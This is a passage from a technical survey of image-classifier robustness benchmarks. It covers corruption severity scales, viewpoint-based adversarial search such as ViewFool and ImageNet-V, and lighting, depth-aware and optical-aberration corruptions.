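| 2 | 24.3 | 0.316 | 35.6 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 22.9 | 0.402 | 27.4 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 0.462 | 24.2 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 0.544 | 21.3 | 0.491 |

Level 1 in ImageNet-C is about as strong as level 3 in the ARNIQA set, and level 2 in ImageNet-C is about as strong as level 4 in the ARNIQA set. Level 1 in the ARNIQA set leaves the image practically unchanged. If one classifier keeps its accuracy at "Gaussian blur, level 3" in the ARNIQA set and another loses accuracy at level 3 in ImageNet-C, the stronger blur in ImageNet-C may explain the entire difference.

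The mismatch between corruptions within ImageNet-C is just as large. At level 3, JPEG compression leaves a PSNR of 26.7 decibels and Gaussian noise only 15.8. Some corruptions also have unevenly spaced levels, notably spatter, whose PSNR falls by 14 decibels between levels 1 and 2 and by less than 3.5 in each later step. Saturation changes the image less at level 3 than at level 2 by both measures, so a classifier may do better at level 3 simply because the image is easier.

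Measured severity helps expose such cases but doesn't provide a single correct scale. By PSNR, the weakest Gaussian noise changes an image more than the strongest JPEG compression (22.3 decibels against 24.4). LPIPS ranks them in the opposite order, with 0.329 for the noise and 0.416 for the compression. Becker and colleagues present their measurements as descriptions of the images and do not claim that they predict how hard an image is for a model.

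### When a higher level is easier for the model

A model may also be more accurate under a visibly stronger corruption. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests for this in vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. It applies 42 corruptions at low, middle and high severity, and its main analysis covers nine models. The paper counts a violation when a model loses more accuracy at the low level than at the middle one, or more at the middle level than at the high one.

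On MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on the image, 30.2% of model-corruption pairs had a violation, compared with 56.1% on MMMU-Pro, which tests specialist knowledge and reasoning. The average rank correlation between severity level and loss of accuracy was 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy always fell further at a higher level. If the three losses came in random order with no ties, the violation rate would be about 83% and the average correlation would be zero. The levels therefore carry some information about difficulty on both sets, but much less on MMMU-Pro.

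Some of these violations are probably noise. Saxena and colleagues tested on 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, and a difference of one question is enough to produce a violation. They argue that their results reflect true model behavior because they fixed the random seeds, so every model received the same corrupted images. Fixed seeds make the results repeatable, but another sample of questions could produce a different order. Noise is a bigger problem on MMMU-Pro because the models can answer many of its questions without the image. Removing the image lowered their scores by only 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench.

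Glass blur, which moves nearby pixels around and blurs the result, is a more convincing case. On MMBench, the Qwen family of models lost 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 points at the low, middle and high levels, and the InternVL family lost 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1. Both families did worst on the mildest version. Saxena and colleagues list only the width of the blur as changing between levels, so a wider blur may smooth over the displaced pixels. By contrast, the strongest JPEG compression lowered the two families' scores by only 0.3 and 0.6 points.

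These models differ from ordinary classifiers in task and design, so their violation rates don't apply to those classifiers. But the glass blur result is a reason for caution about step 4 of VCR, which fits a curve that can never rise. If accuracy did recover at a higher v, the fitted curve would flatten the recovery.

### When five points are enough

Five levels may be enough, since a defender of ImageNet-C could argue that accuracy usually changes gradually and a line through five points shows nearly everything. Existing experiments with finer grids don't settle whether this is right. Dünkel and colleagues tested several network architectures on seven levels of the ImageNet-C contrast corruption and found that the ranking by accuracy drop changed from level to level. They conclude that a single overall average fails to capture these changes. Their result supports reporting accuracy at each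 level, which is already possible with five, but it doesn't show that the two extra levels were necessary.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, used 20 preset values per corruption parameter. This grid is much denser than ImageNet-C's, but they did not check how much of the visual range it covers. Shen and colleagues describe its purpose as testing methods that adapt a network while conditions change over time, rather than measuring robustness in general.

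How much five points can miss depends on what one assumes about the curve. Suppose that accuracy never rises with severity. The accuracy between two neighboring levels must then lie between the accuracies at those levels. If n equal steps run from the clean images to the highest severity S, the average height of the curve is known to within a band of width

[A(0) − A(S)] / n.

For a classifier that falls from 76% to 26%, the band is 10 points wide with five steps and 2.5 points wide with 20. If the curve is also smooth, interpolation is much more accurate than these widths suggest. The error of a straight line between two levels is at most Kd²/8, where d is the distance between the levels and K is the largest curvature of the accuracy curve between them. Using four times as many steps divides that limit by 16, but if the curve bends gently, the error may be negligible even with five.

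If one classifier leads at level 2 and another at level 3, and both accuracy curves are continuous, the curves must cross somewhere in between. If the same classifier leads at both levels, the curves may still cross twice. For example, suppose classifier F falls from 70% to 60% between the two levels, and classifier G from 66% to 58%. F leads at both levels, but if most of its drop comes just after level 2 and most of G's comes just before level 3, G leads for most of the interval. Without an assumption of smoothness, F is certain to lead throughout only if its accuracy at level 3 is higher than G's at level 2.

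Accuracy falls suddenly when many images fail at about the same severity. Average accuracy over thousands of photographs usually declines smoothly because different photographs fail at different points, but sometimes a shift pushes many of them toward the same wrong label at once. Dünkel and colleagues suspect this happens with generated cartoon images, which a classifier may start to label "comic book". Pixel corruptions can also produce steep falls. Under uniform noise, Shen and colleagues found that the larger of two versions of DeiT, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, was more accurate up to about v = 0.8. Its accuracy then fell rapidly to far below that of the smaller version. A suite that stopped at 0.8 would have ranked the larger version first and missed the reversal.

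Interpolation cannot estimate performance beyond the last level. Becker and colleagues report that object detectors may remain fairly stable over the usual five levels and then deteriorate sharply under stronger corruption. Below the first level, clean accuracy provides another point for interpolation, but for Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C the gap between clean images and the first level covers about half of the measured scale.

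Five levels are a reasonable start if they cover the range of interest and their measured severities rise steadily. A tester can add levels between neighboring ones where accuracy drops sharply, or where two classifiers score too closely to tell which is more accurate in between. For a corruption with a continuous setting, such as Gaussian blur, each extra level requires only another pass through the test images.

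## How does a classifier behave as the viewpoint changes?

A camera has six settings, three for position and three for orientation, whereas Gaussian blur has one. For a single object, testers usually describe the viewpoint by azimuth (the side from which the camera looks), elevation (its angle above or below the object), roll (its tilt about the line of sight) and distance. Testing every combination of five levels for each of the six settings would require 5⁶ = 15,625 images per object.

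Viewpoint also has no natural order from mild to severe. Azimuth wraps around, and a larger turn can change the image less than a smaller one. Turning a bus by 180 degrees can bring back an almost identical side view, whereas turning it by 90 degrees replaces the side with the front. The effect of a turn depends on the object, too. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) found that a classifier recognized ball-like objects in random poses far better than vehicles and street furniture.

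### From a curve to a map

For viewpoint, a map over camera positions takes the place of the accuracy curve. If Rᵢ(ψ, θ) is the picture of object i from azimuth ψ and elevation θ, with roll and distance fixed, and cᵢ is its label, then

A(ψ, θ) = (number of objects i with f(Rᵢ(ψ, θ)) = cᵢ) / N.

A map for a single object shows whether the classifier is right or wrong at each camera position. Each region of correct views has a boundary rather than a single failure point, and the distance to that boundary depends on the direction in which the camera moves.

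Equal steps in angle do not cover equal areas of the sphere around the object, so a plain average over the map gives too much weight to high views. The circle of views at 60 degrees of elevation is half as long as the one at zero, so each view on it gets twice the weight it should, relative to a view at zero. Weighting each value by cos θ, where θ is the elevation, corrects this. A tester may also prefer weights that reflect where cameras are usually placed.

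Alcorn and colleagues drew such maps for Google's Inception-v3 classifier by changing the pitch and roll of 15 four-wheeled vehicles. The views it classified correctly formed small, isolated regions, and it misclassified 83% of the sampled poses for all 15 vehicles. A flat map can vary only two settings, so the others stayed fixed. A grid with 30-degree steps in azimuth and five elevations has 60 views, and adding 12 roll angles and five distances raises that to 3,600 per object. Because the number of views grows so quickly, many experiments sample viewpoints at random or search for ones that cause errors.

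### Four ways to move the camera

| Source of views | Control of viewpoint | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| 3D models | Exact, from any position | Depends on the models' shapes and surface textures |
| Neural reconstructions of objects | Exact, best near the original camera positions | Close to photographs, with small rendering errors |
| Turntable or orbit video | Only along the recorded path | Real images |
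| Photographs sorted by pose | None, though pose labels record the angle | Real images, with other differences mixed in |

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, each from a different traffic-related ImageNet class. Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83% of ordinary views of these models, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs, so the artificial look of the images did not in itself prevent correct classification. When the team posed the models to match unusual photographs that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, the classifier also mislabelled 98.3% of the renderings.

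A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a small network that learns from photographs of one object taken from known camera positions, without a 3D model. For any point in space and any viewing direction, it predicts a color and a density, and a program adds these up along each line of sight to produce a new view. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) used this method in *ViewFool* with 100 pictures per object.

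Videos and photographs need no rendering, but the tester is limited to the views they contain. In CO3D's 18,619 videos, a camera circles everyday objects, mostly from slightly above, so the collection covers azimuth well and elevation poorly. The OOD-CV photographs include unusual poses, but photographs of different chairs differ in more than viewing angle.

Unlike other viewpoint changes, camera roll can be imitated almost perfectly by rotating a finished photograph, apart from the corners. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) rotated ImageNet photographs by random multiples of 45 degrees, including zero. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 49.0%. The accuracy of CLIP, which matches images with text, fell only from 77.1% to 67.0%. ImageNet-P's tilt sequences imitate a viewpoint change in a similar way, but over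 a much narrower range.

### Random poses

Alcorn and colleagues then placed each of the 30 objects at random positions and angles against a plain background. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in 3.09% of these poses. It made confident mistakes across the full range of positions and angles, while its correct answers clustered at certain angles and at short distances.

The figure depends heavily on the range of poses chosen. The poses included upside-down buses, objects very close to the camera and objects so distant that they filled little of the picture. Allowing greater distances would have lowered the score without any change in the classifier. Alcorn and colleagues themselves consider classifying an object in an arbitrary pose to be an ill-posed task. Dong and colleagues kept the camera within limits meant to leave the object recognisable, and ResNet-50 labelled 46% of random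 views correctly. The two studies also used different networks and objects, so the range may not explain the whole gap.

A second experiment measured how small a change can cause an error. For each object, the team took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly, changed one setting at a time to 100 random values, and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. This was typically 10.3 degrees for yaw (a turn about the vertical axis), 8.0 for pitch and 9.2 for roll. A sideways shift of two pixels or a 5.4% change in apparent size could also cause an error.

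These numbers are similar to failure points, except that they aren't measured from an ordinary view. If only about 3% of poses are correct, many of the starting poses probably lie near the edge of an island. The experiment therefore doesn't show that tilting a normal photograph of a bus by eight degrees usually causes a classifier to get it wrong. But 100 random values can miss the smallest change that causes an error, so the true distances may be shorter than those reported.

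The mistakes also carried over to other models. AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of the poses on which Inception-v3 had been confidently wrong, and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4%. The AlexNet result is weak evidence of shared weaknesses, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.7% of random poses of the same objects. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, provides better evidence. For the 13 objects in its vocabulary, it was right on 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and on 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had mislabelled.

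### Searching for harmful viewpoints

Random sampling estimates average accuracy, but it may miss a small region where the classifier fails. ViewFool, the method of Dong and colleagues, looks for such regions directly. For each object, it adjusts a probability distribution p over the six camera settings v to maximise

E over v from p of L(f(R(v)), c) + λH(p),

where R(v) is the rendered view and c is the correct label. The loss L is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. H is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of its spread, and λ sets how much that spread counts.

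The search runs as follows:

1. Draw 50 camera positions from the current distribution and render the object from each.
2. Run the classifier on the images and compute its loss.
3. Move the center of the distribution toward positions with a high loss and adjust its width, which the entropy term tends to increase.
4. Repeat 100 times.

The method uses only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on classifiers whose internals are hidden. Computing the exact gradient through the renderer would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for a 400-by-400-pixel image.

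Without the entropy term, the best distribution would shrink to a single point, because the average loss over a region cannot exceed the loss at its worst viewpoint. A single point is of little practical use, since nobody can place a real camera exactly there. The error at that point might also come from a flaw in the reconstruction, which is unlikely to cause the same error across a whole range of angles.

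Dong and colleagues tested this reasoning on 100 synthetic objects. Because these objects also existed as ordinary 3D models, the team could check each harmful viewpoint without the NeRF. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Search | Spread of yaw (standard deviation) | Errors across the region (%) | Errors at its center (%) | Errors at its center, original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without entropy term (λ = 0) | 4.6° | 92.0 | 96 | 87 |
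| With entropy term (λ = 0.01) | 21.6° | 88.8 | 98 | 91 |

The entropy term made the regions almost five times as wide in yaw, yet ResNet-50 still failed on nearly nine in ten views. With the entropy term, the failure rate also fell less when the original 3D model replaced the reconstruction.

The team then reconstructed eight real objects from phone pictures, searched for viewpoints that cause misclassification, and filmed each object from around the viewpoint found. ResNet-50 mislabelled between 81% and 100% of the video frames for seven of the objects, including a school bus, a shoe and a pineapple. It labelled the eighth, an orange, correctly in every frame.

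### The average view and the worst view

On the 100 synthetic objects, ResNet-50 correctly labelled 81% of the images used to build the reconstructions, 46% of random views within the camera limits, 11% of views from the harmful regions and 2% of views at the centers of those regions. The 46% figure might matter most to someone who films objects from every side, while someone who needs a guarantee would look at the 2% figure.

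"Worst view" can itself mean two things. Suppose three classifiers see 12 mugs from 12 camera positions each:

- Classifier A mislabels every mug from the same three positions behind the handle.
- Classifier B mislabels each mug from four positions, which differ from mug to mug, so that there are four errors at every position.
- Classifier C mislabels four of the mugs from every position and never makes a mistake on the other eight.

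| | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy at the worst shared position (%) | Accuracy at each mug's own worst position (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| C | 67 | 67 | 67 |

A has the best average accuracy but fails completely when the mugs are seen from behind. B and C have identical accuracy maps, but searching for a fooling viewpoint separately for each mug would fool B on all 12 mugs and C on only four. ViewFool searches each object separately, so its results correspond to the last column, which can't be worked out from an accuracy map for a group of objects.

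### Test images chosen to fool one model

Dong and colleagues turned their search results into a fixed test set, ImageNet-V, with 100 views of each of the 100 objects on a white background. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested were 70% to 80% accurate on ordinary views, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%. It came from a very large transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. Training against adversarial attacks did not lead to good scores, and neither did two ways of altering the training images that help against corruptions.

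All 10,000 images come from regions that the search found by attacking ResNet-50, which puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 20% of all views, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test set of only the first one's mistakes, the first would score 0% and the second 80%, although they are equally accurate over all views. A related classifier that shares half of the first one's mistakes would score 50%.

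To estimate the size of this effect, one can compare the views found by attacking ResNet-50 with those found by attacking ViT-B/16, a transformer. Dong and colleagues ran nine other classifiers on both sets, and six of the results show the pattern:

| Classifier | Type | Errors on views found against ResNet-50 (%) | Errors on views found against ViT-B/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 87 | 83 |
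| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 82 | 79 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Convolutional | 83 | 75 |
| Mixer-B | Neither | 90 | 86 |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 69 | 69 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 60 | 59 |

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. All six convolutional networks in the experiment had higher error rates on the views found against ResNet-50 than on the other set, by 1.6 to 7.7 percentage points, while the two transformers did about equally well on both. We would expect this pattern if views found against one network were especially hard for networks of the same family. But Mixer-B, which belongs to neither family, also did worse on the ResNet-50 views, by 4.7 points, so part of the difference may be because the search against ResNet-50 found views that are harder in general.

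The fairest worst-case comparison runs a separate search against every classifier. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) did this for four classifiers with ViewFool. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 64% on random views and 92% on the views found against it. Swin-B's error rates were 20% and 74%. Swin-B was still better in the worst case, so its lead on ImageNet-V is not merely a product of how the views were selected, but its advantage shrank from 44 points to 18. A classifier that rarely fails on average can still have, for most objects, a region of viewpoints that causes errors.

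### Training on the harmful views

Alcorn and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding misclassified poses of their 30 objects to AlexNet's training images. The error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but it was still 89.2% on random poses of seven objects that were not in the training images. The network had apparently learned to recognize those 30 objects from all sides, but not their classes in general.

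Ruan and colleagues used a larger dataset of 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 classes, with nine objects per class for training and one for testing. Their search method, GMVFool, replaces ViewFool's single region with a mixture of up to 15, since a classifier can fail on an object from the front and from above without failing in between. Training alternates between searching for viewpoints with a high loss and adjusting the network to reduce that loss. To save time, they run a new search for only one object per class in each round, and sometimes reuse one object's harmful regions for others in its class. They found that these regions were similar for four different sofas, for example.

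The table shows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 100 classes and on views found by GMVFool.

| Added to the training photographs | ResNet-50, photographs (%) | ResNet-50, harmful views (%) | ViT-B/16, photographs (%) | ViT-B/16, harmful views (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 9.0 | 92.9 | 29.1 |
| Usual views | 85.8 | 19.3 | 92.8 | 46.5 |
| Random views | 85.8 | 33.5 | 92.8 | 67.3 |
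| Views found by GMVFool | 85.7 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 83.1 |

The training barely reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. Random views alone accounted for about half of the improvement for ResNet-50 and 70% of it for ViT-B/16, and the search accounted for the rest. Unlike AlexNet in the earlier experiment, these networks improved on new objects, perhaps because they were trained on nine examples of each class instead of one.

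On real images the gains were much smaller. ResNet-50 rose from 64.7% to 66.0% on CO3D and from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual angles and backgrounds. Either the network had partly learned how rendered objects look, or these collections contain few of the views on which the training helps. Photographing real objects from the harmful viewpoints, as in the experiment with the school bus and the orange, could distinguish between the two explanations.

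Ruan and colleagues also built ImageNet-V+, a test set of nearly 100,000 harmful views. The best of 40 standard classifiers scored 29.4% on it, and ViT-B/16 after the new training scored 75.5%. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the training. ImageNet-V+ consists of 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 classes, the same numbers as the training collection, and Ruan and colleagues don't say in the main text whether the objects are different. The trained network had also specialised in those 100 classes, whereas the others had general ImageNet training. The held-out results in the table are therefore more reliable evidence.

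An extended version, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), adds ViewRS, which calculates a certified radius, a distance within which a change of viewpoint provably leaves the prediction unchanged. A search that finds no errors does not prove that none exist, so the two methods complement each other.

Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *NOVUM*, changed the network instead of the training views. Their classifier stores a simple box-shaped 3D model for each class, with learned features attached to points on its surface. Training requires photographs with pose labels, which ordinary classifiers don't need, to match points on the box to parts of the picture. To classify a new image, the classifier measures how well the image's features match those of each class, without checking their arrangement, so it can recognise an object when only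 a few parts are visible. They report that it is much more robust than standard networks on OOD-CV and on corrupted and partly covered objects.

### Foundation models at their worst views

The accuracy of foundation models such as CLIP still depends on viewpoint, even though they are trained on far larger and more varied image collections than ImageNet. Singhal and colleagues tested OV-Seg, a version of CLIP adapted to objects without backgrounds, on Objaverse-LVIS, a large collection of labelled 3D models. They removed objects with confusing labels, rendered each of the remaining 14,789 from 36 positions above the horizon, and ranked the views by the probability that OV-Seg gave to the correct label. OV-Seg classified only 12% of the objects correctly from their lowest-ranked views.

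Their remedy, FoCAL, changes the input image and leaves the classifier unchanged. A generator called TRELLIS builds a 3D object from the single image and renders it from 60 new positions. FoCAL then uses CLIP and an image generator to score how typical each view looks, and passes the most typical one to the classifier. Accuracy at the worst views rose from 12% to 62%. The procedure took about 13 seconds per image.

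Much of that gain came simply from replacing the original view. Giving the classifier a random one of the 60 generated views already reached 56% at the worst views. Each worst view was the worst of 36 for that classifier, so almost any other view was likely to be better. Choosing a typical view mattered more where the original was already good. At each object's best view, FoCAL scored 93% and the random choice 75%.

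The CO3D experiment has the same feature. Singhal and colleagues looked for videos in which OV-Seg gave the correct label a probability above 80% in at least one frame and below 30% in another, and then picked a random frame from below the threshold. After a check of image quality, 1,504 frames remained. Accuracy on them was as follows:

| Treatment of the frame | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7 |
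| Random rotation of the flat picture | 38.8 |
| TRELLIS, always the same view | 45.9 |
| FoCAL | 49.5 |

Rotating a flat picture reveals no new side of the object, yet it recovered three quarters of FoCAL's improvement, so many of these errors were not caused by the camera angle hiding something essential. Singhal and colleagues suggest that selecting frames by low probability may pick out extreme cases that a small disturbance can undo, like adversarial examples. The 5.7% is also not an estimate of accuracy on orbit videos in general, because the selection required the classifier to be unsure of the correct label.

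The classifier tested was derived from CLIP, a 2021 model, so the results provide little evidence about the multimodal models of 2026. The same 36 views could be used to test those models, provided that a separate model or a fixed rule ranked the views.

### Are some views hard for people too?

A street sign seen edge-on is a thin line, and a mug seen from directly above may look like a bowl. Some researchers try to keep such views out of their tests. Singhal and colleagues shifted all their camera positions by 10 degrees because perfectly aligned views remove clues to an object's shape. Dong and colleagues limited the camera's range, and they describe the views they found that harm accuracy as natural and recognisable. Alcorn and colleagues did not limit rotation, so their test probably includes the largest share of views that would puzzle a person.

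The label list adds another ambiguity. ResNet-50 labeled one of Dong and colleagues' photographs of a real keyboard "space bar", which is a separate ImageNet class. This counts as an error in the test, though a person might find the label reasonable.

The researchers who built the tests made these judgments themselves. ImageNet-V compares 40 classifiers with one another but not with people, so we can't tell from its scores how many of the classifiers' errors a person would avoid. A human baseline would require volunteers to label the same views from the same set of labels, as in Shen and colleagues' study of corruptions. Researchers could then remove the views that most volunteers mislabel or put them in a separate category.

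The time volunteers get to view each picture would need more thought than it does for blur or noise. Singhal and colleagues draw on psychological research, going back to 1971, on how people mentally rotate unfamiliar objects toward a familiar position. Mental rotation takes time, so volunteers who see an upside-down bus for 200 milliseconds may do much worse than volunteers who can look for as long as they like. A classifier would therefore look closer to human performance if the volunteers had a short exposure than if they had a long one, even if its answers stayed the same.

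## What happens when lighting, focus and camera settings vary?

ImageNet-C's corruptions alter the finished image. A change in lighting, focus or exposure acts earlier, before the camera's software turns the sensor's signal into an image. Its effect therefore depends on information that the finished image may no longer contain, such as how far away each object was or the original brightness of an area that came out pure white.

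### Several causes of blur

ImageNet-C's defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average over a small disc around it. The weights for this average form a kernel, and the same kernel applies everywhere in the picture. In a real camera, the size of the disc depends on distance. For a simple lens with focal length F and aperture number N, focused at distance d₀, a point at distance d spreads over a disc on the sensor with diameter

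b = (F² / N) × |d − d₀| / [d (d₀ − F)].

If a 50 mm lens at f/2 is focused on a dog two metres away, the dog is sharp, but each point on a wall four metres away spreads over 0.32 mm of the sensor. With a sensor 36 mm wide, that is two pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. At f/16, the spread is a quarter of a pixel. Applying the same blur kernel to the whole image would instead blur the dog as much as the wall.

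Blur from camera motion can also depend on depth. If the camera slides sideways during the exposure, near objects smear more than distant ones. Lens aberrations, imperfections in how a lens focuses light, can spread a point into a comet or a cross instead of a disc, and the shape can change between the center and the edge of the picture and from one color to another. A uniform kernel does match some real blur, though. Becker and colleagues note that smoothing by a camera's own software often affects the whole picture equally.

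### Why both too little and too much light are hard

A brightness filter applies the same rule to every pixel, so it can't reproduce the effect of moving a lamp. Moving a lamp from a dog's left to its right darkens one side of the dog, lightens the other and moves the shadow on the ground. Two pixels that start with the same value may therefore have to change in opposite directions.

A longer exposure does brighten the whole picture, but only up to the sensor's limit. If E is the light reaching a point on the sensor per second, t the exposure time and g the amplification, the pixel value is roughly

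p = min(255, g × E × t + noise).

Two patches of fur might have pixel values of 51 and 153. Doubling the exposure gives 102 and 255, because the second value would be 306 but is capped at 255. At five times the original exposure, both patches are 255, so the boundary between them disappears. Darkening the file afterwards makes both patches grey but does not bring the boundary back.

Too little light makes an image noisy. Light arrives as photons, and a photon count that averages n varies by about √n. This noise is 1% of the signal for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. Raising the ISO setting brightens the picture by amplifying the signal, but it amplifies the noise too.

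Accuracy may rise with exposure, peak and then fall, so an image can have two failure points, one on the dark side and one on the bright side. A tester can measure exposure H in stops from a reference H₀, u = log₂(H/H₀), where each stop doubles or halves the light. The best reference depends on the scene, since a white dog on snow saturates the sensor at a lower exposure than a black dog on grass.

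### Adding depth to existing photographs

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, created 20 corruptions, most of which take the shape of the scene into account. For ordinary photographs, such as those in ImageNet, they estimate the distance of every pixel with a network called MiDaS. The estimated distances then determine the effects:

- **Focus:** Their program divides the picture into layers by distance, keeps one layer sharp, blurs the others according to their distance from it, and puts the layers back together.
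- **Camera motion:** It turns the picture into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera along a short path, fills the gaps that appear behind objects, and combines the views.
- **Fog:** It mixes each pixel's original color R with the color of the fog, A, to give R·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd), d is the distance and β is the thickness of the fog.

With an attenuation coefficient of β = 0.1 per metre, fog lets through 82% of the light from a dog two metres away, but only 14% of the light from a tree 20 metres away. ImageNet-C adds fog without accounting for distance.

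Estimated depth seems good enough for this purpose. Kar and colleagues corrupted 1,280 images of scanned rooms, once with the true depth and once with the estimated depth, and a test network's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.79. They also compared their focus effect with one made in Adobe After Effects and found a correlation of 0.80, which was stronger than the correlation for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. The test network in both experiments estimated the direction that each surface faces, so the results may not carry over exactly to classifiers. For the same task, *Omnidata* (2021) reports that training with depth-dependent refocusing gave more robustness than training with flat blur, even when the test images had flat blur.

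To compare their new corruptions with those in ImageNet-C, Kar and colleagues adjusted the strength of each new corruption that has an ImageNet-C counterpart until both had the same average SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, at each of the five levels. They then correlated the errors that different corruptions caused. The mean correlation was 0.32 between pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions, 0.28 between pairs of new ones and 0.30 between one of each. They conclude that the two sets overlap little, though by this measure the new corruptions differ from the old ones about as much as the old ones differ from each other.

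On classification, the two benchmarks mostly agree about which networks are better. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, report mCEs on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-3DCC, which applies the newer corruptions to ImageNet photographs. Eleven of their networks, before the authors' own improvement, rank in the same order on both, apart from a tie on ImageNet-C. The benchmarks differ more on how much a robustness method helps. Yang and colleagues' method favors the parts of a network whose signals change least under corruption, and it lowered the mCE by more on ImageNet-C:

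| Network | ImageNet-C, before → after | ImageNet-3DCC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 73.2 → 71.3 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 70.3 → 68.3 |
| WideResNet-50 | 71.7 → 68.5 | 68.9 → 67.7 |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 66.5 → 61.5 | 62.3 → 60.9 |

The average improvement across ten networks was 3.7 points on ImageNet-C and 1.7 on ImageNet-3DCC. Kar and colleagues had similarly found that adding DeepAugment to AugMix (two methods of altering training images) helped much more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC, their own benchmark. Each score is relative to AlexNet's errors on the same benchmark, so the lower scores on ImageNet-3DCC don't mean that it is easier.

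### Moving the lamp

Kar and colleagues vary the lighting using full 3D models of rooms, rendered in Blender. Depth estimated from a single photograph is not enough to relight a scene properly, because the photograph doesn't show surfaces that face away from the camera and may cast shadows. Their "flash" corruption puts a lamp at the camera, "shadow" puts one at a random place outside the picture, and "multi-illumination" adds several lamps of different brightness.

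The positions and strengths of these lamps are continuous, so a tester could move a lamp in steps as small as those of a camera in a pose experiment and map accuracy over lamp positions. The lamp's angle, like azimuth, wouldn't measure severity. Some positions would also be unfair tests, because a dog lit only from behind may be a black outline that people can't identify either.

Kar and colleagues' main lighting results are for networks that estimate depth and surface direction. These results show that lighting changes can be rendered and tested systematically, but they don't show at which lamp position a classifier would begin to mislabel an image.

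### Different lenses, different blur

Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, tested whether the shape of a blur matters when its size stays about the same. Their benchmark, OpticsBench, starts from the physics of a lens. A perfect lens would bring all the light from a distant point together in step. In a real lens, the light passing through some parts of the opening runs slightly ahead or behind. If W(x, y) is this error at each point of the opening, in wavelengths, then

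W = A₁Z₁ + A₂Z₂ + …,

where each Z is a standard pattern called a Zernike polynomial and each A is its strength. Some patterns correspond to familiar faults, such as astigmatism, which blurs a point more in one direction than another, or coma, which gives it a tail. The blur kernel is

h = |ℱ[P · exp(−2πiW)]|²,

where P is 1 inside the lens opening and 0 outside it, and ℱ is the two-dimensional Fourier transform. Müller and colleagues calculate a separate kernel for each color channel.

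They made 40 blur kernels from eight patterns at five severities and grouped them into four corruptions. They matched each kernel to ImageNet-C's disc kernel at the same severity by comparing how much fine detail was lost, both in theory and on test charts. They ran 70 networks on a million blurred ImageNet photographs.

The shape of the blur affected how the networks ranked. Their rankings under the new blurs had a mean Kendall correlation of only 0.276 with their ranking under the disc. Ignoring ties, about 64% of pairs of networks were in the same order, compared with 50% expected for unrelated rankings. Some of the disagreement may come from networks with almost equal accuracy, whose order a small difference can change. Accuracy also fell sharply at the strongest astigmatism, by almost 65 points for ResNet-50 and 52 for a version trained with DeepAugment, compared with clean images.

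A training experiment gives clearer evidence that shape matters. Müller and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the optical kernels. The table shows the accuracy of DenseNet-161 at the middle severity.

| Blur | Ordinary training (%) | Training with optical kernels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C disc | 32.0 | 50.4 |
| Astigmatism | 26.8 | 57.0 |
| Coma | 29.5 | 57.8 |
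| Defocus and spherical aberration | 27.0 | 56.7 |
| Trefoil (a three-lobed shape) | 30.1 | 59.7 |

The disc was the easiest of the five blurs before this training and the hardest after it, and it was the only one whose kernel the training did not include. The training helped with blur in general, but part of the improvement was specific to the kernel shapes it included.

OpticsBench applies one blur kernel to the whole image. Müller and colleagues justify this by treating each small image as a crop from a larger photograph, so the blur would hardly vary within it. They add that blur changes little with depth beyond a certain distance, which is several metres for a typical car camera. Their strongest blurs are larger than a real lens would normally produce over a whole image, although a distant pedestrian only tens of pixels high could be blurred that much. OpticsBench also tests each blur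 pattern separately, although real lenses combine several aberrations.

### Photographing the same pictures again

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) also tested camera settings, using a physical camera, in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed 2,000 labelled photographs from 200 classes on a screen in a dark room and photographed them again. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images. The test half uses 1,000 of the originals, each photographed with the room lights on and off. Under each lighting condition, it has 27 combinations of ISO, exposure time and aperture (three values each) and five shots with automatic exposure. The validation half uses four values of each setting, or 64 combinations.

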